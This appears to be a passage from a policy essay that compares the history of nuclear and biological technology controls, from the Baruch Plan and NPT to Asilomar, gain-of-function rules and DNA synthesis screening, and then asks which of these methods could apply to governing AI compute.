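| 60% | 0.7 | 97% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.1 | 100% |

A country that legally enriches uranium for power station fuel has already done more than half of the work needed to make that uranium weapons-grade.

Nuclear technology is easier to control than most. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, explains that control depends on whether military uses look different from civilian ones and on how deeply a technology is embedded in society. Nuclear equipment is often bulky, usually has some distinctive features, and originated in government programmes. Uranium centrifuges also have few uses outside the nuclear industry.

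### A plan for international ownership

In 1946, consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer first considered letting each country run its own nuclear plants, with a ban on bombs and inspectors to check compliance. They unanimously rejected this. Their report, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, cites an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new way of cheating. Countries would also suspect one another, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

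The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still run power stations on material that the report's consultants wrongly thought nobody could turn into a bomb.

International ownership would greatly simplify inspection. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended, which the report called a "red light". An inspector who found one would not have to work out what the uranium was for, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes.

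The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would have to share what it knew. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that this would probably end the American monopoly sooner, though the consultants thought the monopoly would end anyway.

### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

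President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators that the great powers could not veto. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate.

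Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium supplies. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the process.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months after the treaty took effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

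In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The other delegations understood the abstentions as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Even goodwill might not have been enough, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and the United States could have used that information to bomb them.

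The veto that Baruch insisted on abolishing may have mattered less than he thought. Critics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would break down with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the only real sanction left would have been the threat of war.

### The bargain that replaced it

Governments eventually built something close to the system the consultants had rejected. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs for now but promise to negotiate disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument that the treaty succeeded where Baruch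 had failed because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from anyone else.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits nuclear material much as an accountant audits a warehouse. For each plant, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The amount of plutonium missing from a plant's accounts should be zero, but no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, or 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so material for ten bombs could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and frequent stocktaking. An ordinary power station is much easier to audit because its fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that an inspector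 can count.

The IAEA can report a violation to its board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The agency has no power to arrest anyone or close a plant.

Export controls are meant to keep equipment from countries that would misuse it. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods to restrict and the conditions for selling them. The rules are voluntary, and a determined buyer can look for parts that fall just outside the restrictions.

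### Three tests of the system

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared sites, but it also built a secret weapons programme. The IAEA had accounted only for what Iraq declared, and inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. One of Iraq's methods used large electromagnets, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and then largely abandoned. In 1997, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test for traces of undeclared work, but countries can decline to sign it.

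The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got around export controls. In the 1970s, he worked for a Dutch company that served a European enrichment business and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, then sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies in several countries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. In 2003, German and Italian authorities intercepted a shipment of these parts, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards.

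Khan is one of the clearest outliers in nuclear history, because one well-placed person helped three governments. It is less certain whether he was a rogue. He said in 2004 that he had acted without authorisation, but many outside experts doubt that he could have done so much without help from Pakistani officials. His career also shows that building a bomb remains difficult once the secrets are out. Libya had a bomb design and had spent years buying parts, but it still had no working enrichment plant.

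Nuclear accounting worked in North Korea, where inspectors took samples in 1992 that showed the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the danger for more than a decade but did not agree on a way to stop it that they were willing to carry out.

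In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, so these cases don't settle whether the 1946 consultants were right about inspection. The treaty deserves part of the credit. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build bombs, and many other governments never wanted them. Because the treaty and the alliances operated at the same time, nobody can say with much confidence how many nuclear powers there would be with only one of them.

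### Why terrorists have not exploded a bomb

No terrorist group is known to have set off a nuclear explosion, although some have wanted to. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium. An al-Qaeda defector testified in an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan.

No such group has made its own weapons-usable material, almost entirely because it is so difficult to make. Even governments have failed at enrichment, so a group in hiding would have little chance. It would have to steal the material or get it from a state, and controls matter more in preventing that. Thieves now have fewer places to try. Fewer than half of the countries that held at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in the early 1990s still do, mainly because governments removed it or converted reactors to other fuel.

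Physicists disagree about how hard it would be for a group to build a bomb once it had enough highly enriched uranium. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. That bomb used about 64 kg of uranium, whereas police have mostly recovered grams of stolen material, and occasionally a few kilograms.

Luck has also played a part. In 2007, armed men got past an electric fence at Pelindaba, a South African site that stored hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They shot a man in the control centre but left without any uranium. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Oak Ridge and painted slogans on the wall of the building that holds much of America's supply of the material. The wall and further defences still stood between them and the uranium, but the site's security was supposed to stop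 intruders before they got that close.

The absence of an attack is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. After 81 years without one, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of an attack was below about 3.6% a year. At that rate, there would be an 84% chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years. The true rate may be far lower. We can't establish that from the record alone, but the difficulty of getting nuclear material is a good reason to think so.

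### Making one insider insufficient

People who work with nuclear weapons do not have to make or steal the material, so the difficulty of getting it offers no protection against them. In the United States, the main safeguard is the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. To launch a land-based missile, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another bunker normally has to do the same.

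Suppose there are 1,000 posts at which a single person could misuse a weapon, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 63%. If misuse instead requires two people at each post to act together, and their intentions are independent, the chance that both are willing at one or more posts is 0.1%.

Personnel screening adds to this protection. Supervisors and doctors watch for drug use, debt, mental illness and other signs of unreliability, and during the Cold War the American military removed thousands of people a year from nuclear duties. If screening makes each person ten times less likely to misuse a weapon, two people acting independently are a hundred times less likely to both do so. Screeners also make mistakes, as they did when they cleared Klaus Fuchs. A second person adds less protection if one insider can recruit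 the other, or if both believe the same false information.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Someone else holds the code, so a soldier or thief who has the weapon can't use it. In 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone sentry. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

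The protection a coded lock gives depends on how people use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. British missile submarines have no such lock and rely on several crew members acting together.

None of these measures restrains a leader who has the authority to order a nuclear attack. An American president can do so without anyone else's agreement. The officers who pass on the order check that it is genuine, but their procedures do not require them to judge whether it is wise.

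### What happened on Arkhipov's submarine

The best-known argument for requiring one more person's consent to a nuclear launch is the story of how Vasili Arkhipov talked a Soviet captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. American ships had dropped small charges near the submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. Its batteries were low and the heat was extreme. According to Vadim Orlov, a communications specialist on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo.

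In the usual version, Savitsky and the political officer had already given the two consents that the rules required. They were breathing the same air, hearing the same explosions and cut off from news from Moscow, so their judgements were far from independent. Arkhipov was under the same strain, but he was a senior officer whom the captain could not simply overrule. He could have been on any of the four submarines sent on the mission.

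Historians have reason to be cautious about this story. Orlov's account became widely known only in 2002, and the commander of another submarine on the mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, is mostly about American aircraft that fired near the submarine after it surfaced, and he did not describe a vote about the torpedo. It is unclear whether he had a formal veto or calmed the captain by argument. If the usual version is right, two officers consented to the launch, and Arkhipov, who was aboard by chance, prevented it by withholding his consent.

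### The regime in late 2026

The NPT still has 191 parties, but they no longer agree on much. In May 2026, a four-week conference to review the treaty ended without a final document, the third failure in a row, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The United States and Iran spent much of it accusing each other of violations. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes a single regional dispute also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force without a final document, but six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

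The nuclear powers have also done little to meet their obligations under the NPT. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators removed from the conference's draft a call for talks on a successor treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT.

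Iran is the most urgent problem. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and knew how much enriched uranium the country had. On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the bombing later that month. Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium.

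Iran had enriched this stock to as much as 60%, so it contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as potentially enough for a bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, but that is not evidence that Iran has. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen.

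In September, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says normal inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Soviet leaders had a similar fear of inspection in 1946.

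Iran could still leave the treaty, as North Korea did. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Iran's foreign ministry says nobody has informed it of a decision to leave.

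## How biologists tried to restrain dangerous research

Nuclear controls work largely because bomb material is hard to make, and biology has no equivalent barrier. The equipment that grows a dangerous microbe can also make vaccines, and scientists have published the genetic sequences of many deadly pathogens, including smallpox. Microbes also multiply, and a single bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can become about a billion in ten hours.

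Nuclear-style accounting would achieve little in biology. Nuclear inspectors look for a missing 8 kg of plutonium, but a biologist could take a sample too small to see and grow more elsewhere. A laboratory could also destroy an illegal stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards. These differences make biology harder to control than nuclear material, but also a closer precedent for AI, since a model's weights are easy to copy and researchers publish many of their methods.

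Most of the controls that biologists and governments have tried since the 1970s restrain only people who accept them or who need government money.

### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He had planned to put the virus's DNA into live *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might infect people.

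In April 1974, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the risks. In an open letter that July, they asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess them. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed".

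About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were scientists, but some were lawyers and officials, and more than a tenth were journalists. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the participants had little data on the risks. Despite objections from some prominent participants, they concluded that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict rules.

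The rules matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For example, work with DNA from animal viruses needed stricter precautions than moving DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. If one barrier failed, the other might still hold. The participants also wanted scientists to hold off on a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines.

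Compliance was high partly because the people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. Berg thinks this won the public's trust. The scientists also feared that if they did not write the rules, politicians would. The pause was a small sacrifice for each of them because it lasted only about seven months before the conference and their rivals stopped too, so no competitor could use it to publish first. Frédéric Joliot-Curie had no assurance that his rivals would hold back when other physicists asked him to keep his results secret in 1939.

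The episode is good evidence that scientists can pause research together, but much weaker evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the claim that the pause was "universally observed" can cover only the work other scientists knew about. The danger also turned out to be small or absent. Berg writes that over the next 30 years, researchers did hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health.

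### What Asilomar left out

Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the scientists at Asilomar were terrified of creating diseases by accident. Critics later attacked the scientists for not discussing whether somebody might use the new methods to make weapons. Berg answers that such uses were still far in the future and that a three-day meeting had to focus on the experiments people were about to do.

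Journalists could report on the discussions, but the public had no part in the decision. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments planned at Harvard and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the council then made the federal guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city.

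Elsewhere, the guidelines still applied only to institutions that NIH funded. In a table of proposed changes, NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its grants, so a company that pays for its own research can follow them voluntarily or ignore them. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, but this policy would also be a condition of funding.

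Berg doubted that another conference like Asilomar could settle later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because he thought they involved commercial interests and moral disagreements. At Asilomar in 1975, nearly everyone wanted the research to continue, so they had a reason to compromise.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same microbe can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

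The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then violated it. Around the time the treaty came into force, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the same general kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked scientists to stop for fear of an accident.

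In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

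Many people worked on the Soviet programme, yet it ran in secret for over 15 years before a senior insider exposed it. Fear of punishment presumably kept many employees quiet, and few of them knew the whole plan. A smaller programme would be easier to hide.

Negotiators began drafting an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defensive research. The first objection is serious, because equipment for making biological weapons also has many peaceful uses. But when American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw test chambers that were hard to explain as part of a medicines business. Inspectors might have raised the alarm earlier, at least about a programme that large.

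The convention has still done some good. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and members must outlaw them at home, which gives police grounds to arrest individuals. But a government willing to lie can break the convention with little risk of anyone proving it.

### The bird flu experiments

The next major dispute was over research meant to help prevent a pandemic. By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes to look for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that somebody could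 copy the method.

In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions of two papers but not the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full later that year.

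The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He objected, but applied and received one. Unlike the pause and the board's advice, the licence requirement was legally binding.

NIH's leaders, whose agency had funded the experiments, publicly defended them as a risk worth taking. Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that the research would help scientists stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that a coronavirus, not H5N1, caused the next one.

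His complaint about timing is the stronger of the two, because a review at publication cannot undo an accident or make the researchers forget what they learned. The arrival of a coronavirus counts against confident claims that studying bird flu identifies the next threat, but it does not show that such work is useless.

### American rules from 2014 to 2026

These experiments are examples of gain-of-function research, which alters a microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review by the health department.

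The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a 2024 policy that brought research on enhanced pathogens and other dual-use biology under one set of rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had already prepared to follow the policy when, on 5 May, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The executive order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

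The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

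- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as helping a microbe spread, making it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one.
- It could have significant negative consequences for society.

If an experiment only might lead to one of these outcomes, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. A scientist whose work unexpectedly produces one must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

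Researchers must declare whether their proposals fall under the policy. The panel may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project falls outside it. If the panel audits the full 25%, a scientist who files one false declaration has a 75% chance of avoiding an audit, and one who files a false declaration every year for four years has about a 32% chance of avoiding every audit. Being caught once could end a career, which should deter most scientists who depend on grants.

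Earlier rules relied on a list of microbes that did not include horsepox. The new policy covers the revival of any extinct microbe that could do serious harm, but it would probably miss a privately funded Canadian project like the horsepox one. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal money are asked to report privately funded work of this kind. The policy allows scientists to design dangerous microbes on a computer as long as they do not make them.

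Replacing the list with a definition has drawbacks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse researchers. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

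Two other defenders, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, wrote in August that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson accuses them of confusing the whole field with its dangerous part, and asks for one example of that part leading to a test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to claims about past benefits, but knowledge from such work could still prove useful later.

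By late 2026, the government had a policy but was still working out how to apply it. The policy's deadlines for agencies to issue their guidance fall between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The suspension from May 2025 continues until the guidance and the review panel are in place.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that build it to order. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins and check who the customer is before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening is the closest thing biology has to a nuclear chokepoint, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it.

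Companies that sell synthetic DNA started screening orders before governments required it. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The U.S. Government's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) followed, but it was voluntary. A framework from April 2024 required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that framework.

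One supplier that does not screen orders can undermine the others. Suppose 90% of suppliers screen orders and refuse dangerous ones, and a buyer picks suppliers at random. The first order has a 10% chance of going through. If refusals have no consequences, a buyer who keeps trying has a 65% chance of success within ten orders. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance stays at 10%. Reporting refused orders therefore matters as much as refusing them. But a buyer who already knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one directly.

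The suppliers are also spread around the world. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share at about 34% and argues that customers could avoid American rules by ordering from more permissive countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the American market is large enough that if foreign suppliers have to screen to sell to American laboratories, many may screen all their customers. This would not give suppliers without American customers a reason to screen.

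Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that it had used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer. The new versions had unfamiliar sequences, but software predicted that many would keep the structure of the originals. The team ran tens of thousands of these sequences through four screening programs, and some missed many of them. The team told the developers before publishing, and after repairs, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

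The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. As with software flaws, defenders benefited from finding the weakness first, but the repair doesn't help with suppliers that don't use the software.

### The screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers by trying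 to get past their checks.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA without an outside supplier. New machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall is concerned about the many older machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter a microbe in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

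Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes the policy but warns that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers so that none of them saw all of it. Records could help investigators connect the orders later. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that knowing about the records would itself deter misuse. That knowledge would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

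The largest gap is that buyers without federal money can still use any supplier. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those calling for a law requiring all American suppliers to screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would require this, but neither had become law when the policy came out.

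### Rules that do not depend on funding

Some American laws apply no matter who pays for the research. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress tightened the rules on a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one of them must register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check. Breaking these rules can be a crime, and developing a biological weapon is a crime whether or not the microbe is on the list.

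The table compares how far each control reaches.

| Control | American researcher with federal money | American laboratory without federal money | Secret government programme abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1974 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Research policy of July 2026 | Loss of funding | Not covered | Not covered |
| Screening policy of November 2026 | Must use certified suppliers | Checked only if its supplier screens all customers | Can make its own DNA |
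| Laws on listed microbes | Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties | Not covered |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Criminal penalties through national law | Criminal penalties through national law | Banned, but nobody inspects |

Criminal law and screening are the only controls in the table that can stop a private actor who won't cooperate. The law works only if someone notices the crime, and a security check can fail to identify an insider, as the FBI believes happened with the anthrax letters. A supplier can stop a buyer by refusing an order, without knowing the buyer's motives, but only if the buyer can't get the material elsewhere. None of the controls can reliably stop a government with its own laboratories.

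### Mirror life

Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. The scientists concluded that such a bacterium might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. One reason to doubt the worst case is that the bacterium might have trouble finding food it could digest, but they thought it could probably find enough. They asked that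 nobody create mirror life unless strong evidence showed it was safe.

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror cells in 2024 had been working towards building one, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal. As at Asilomar, the warning came from people whose own research it would restrict, which made it harder to dismiss as hostility to the field. But Berg and his colleagues asked for a short pause in experiments that many laboratories could already do, whereas the 2024 group asked for open-ended restraint before anyone could make a mirror cell. No company yet sells a product that depends on mirror cells, and few scientists' careers depend on them.

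Scientists discussed the warning about mirror cells in February 2025, at a meeting in Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. They disagree about which of the earlier steps toward a mirror cell to stop. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell.

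The US government went further in July 2026, when its research policy classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so banned federal funding for it. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls this excellent and in line with what many signatories of the warning wanted. The ban does not apply to private money or to other governments. It may still matter more for mirror organisms than for bird flu, because the 2024 group estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large investment. A lone enthusiast could not do that without help from many specialists, any of whom could refuse.

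## Which nuclear and biological methods transfer to AI

AI depends on scarce inputs, as nuclear technology does, but its products are easy to copy, as in biology, so no institution designed for plutonium or pathogens will fit it exactly. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, argues that the nuclear comparison can still be useful.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Some use concepts such as verification and deterrence to describe how rival AI powers might behave. Others draw warnings from the history. For example, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that a plan to lock in one country's lead in AI would look unfair to its rivals. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because in 1946 governments seriously considered giving an international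 body control of the world's uranium.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular control would work. Hatz considers it useful to learn that a nuclear method does not suit AI, so by that standard the comparison could succeed even if it never helps stop an outlier.

### Controlling chips

Controlling advanced chips is the closest AI equivalent to controlling uranium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can share freely. A seller can refuse to supply chips, a regulator can count them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. By comparison, each of the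 dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A chip is most like a centrifuge, a data centre like an enrichment plant, and a trained model like enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues use figures that show how large the data centre has to be. In 2023, the US government told companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A leading chip of the time could perform 990 trillion operations a second, but in practice managed about 30% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,700 chips a year to complete.

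1. One chip therefore performed about 2.97 × 10^14 operations a second.
2. A run of 10^26 operations took about 3.4 × 10^11 seconds of one chip's time, or 94 million chip-hours.
3. With 100,000 chips, the run took about 39 days.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that such a run costs at least $100 million, which is too much for an individual, a university laboratory or a start-up. Rules on AI chips for data centres would also leave most computing unaffected, since only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was of this kind.

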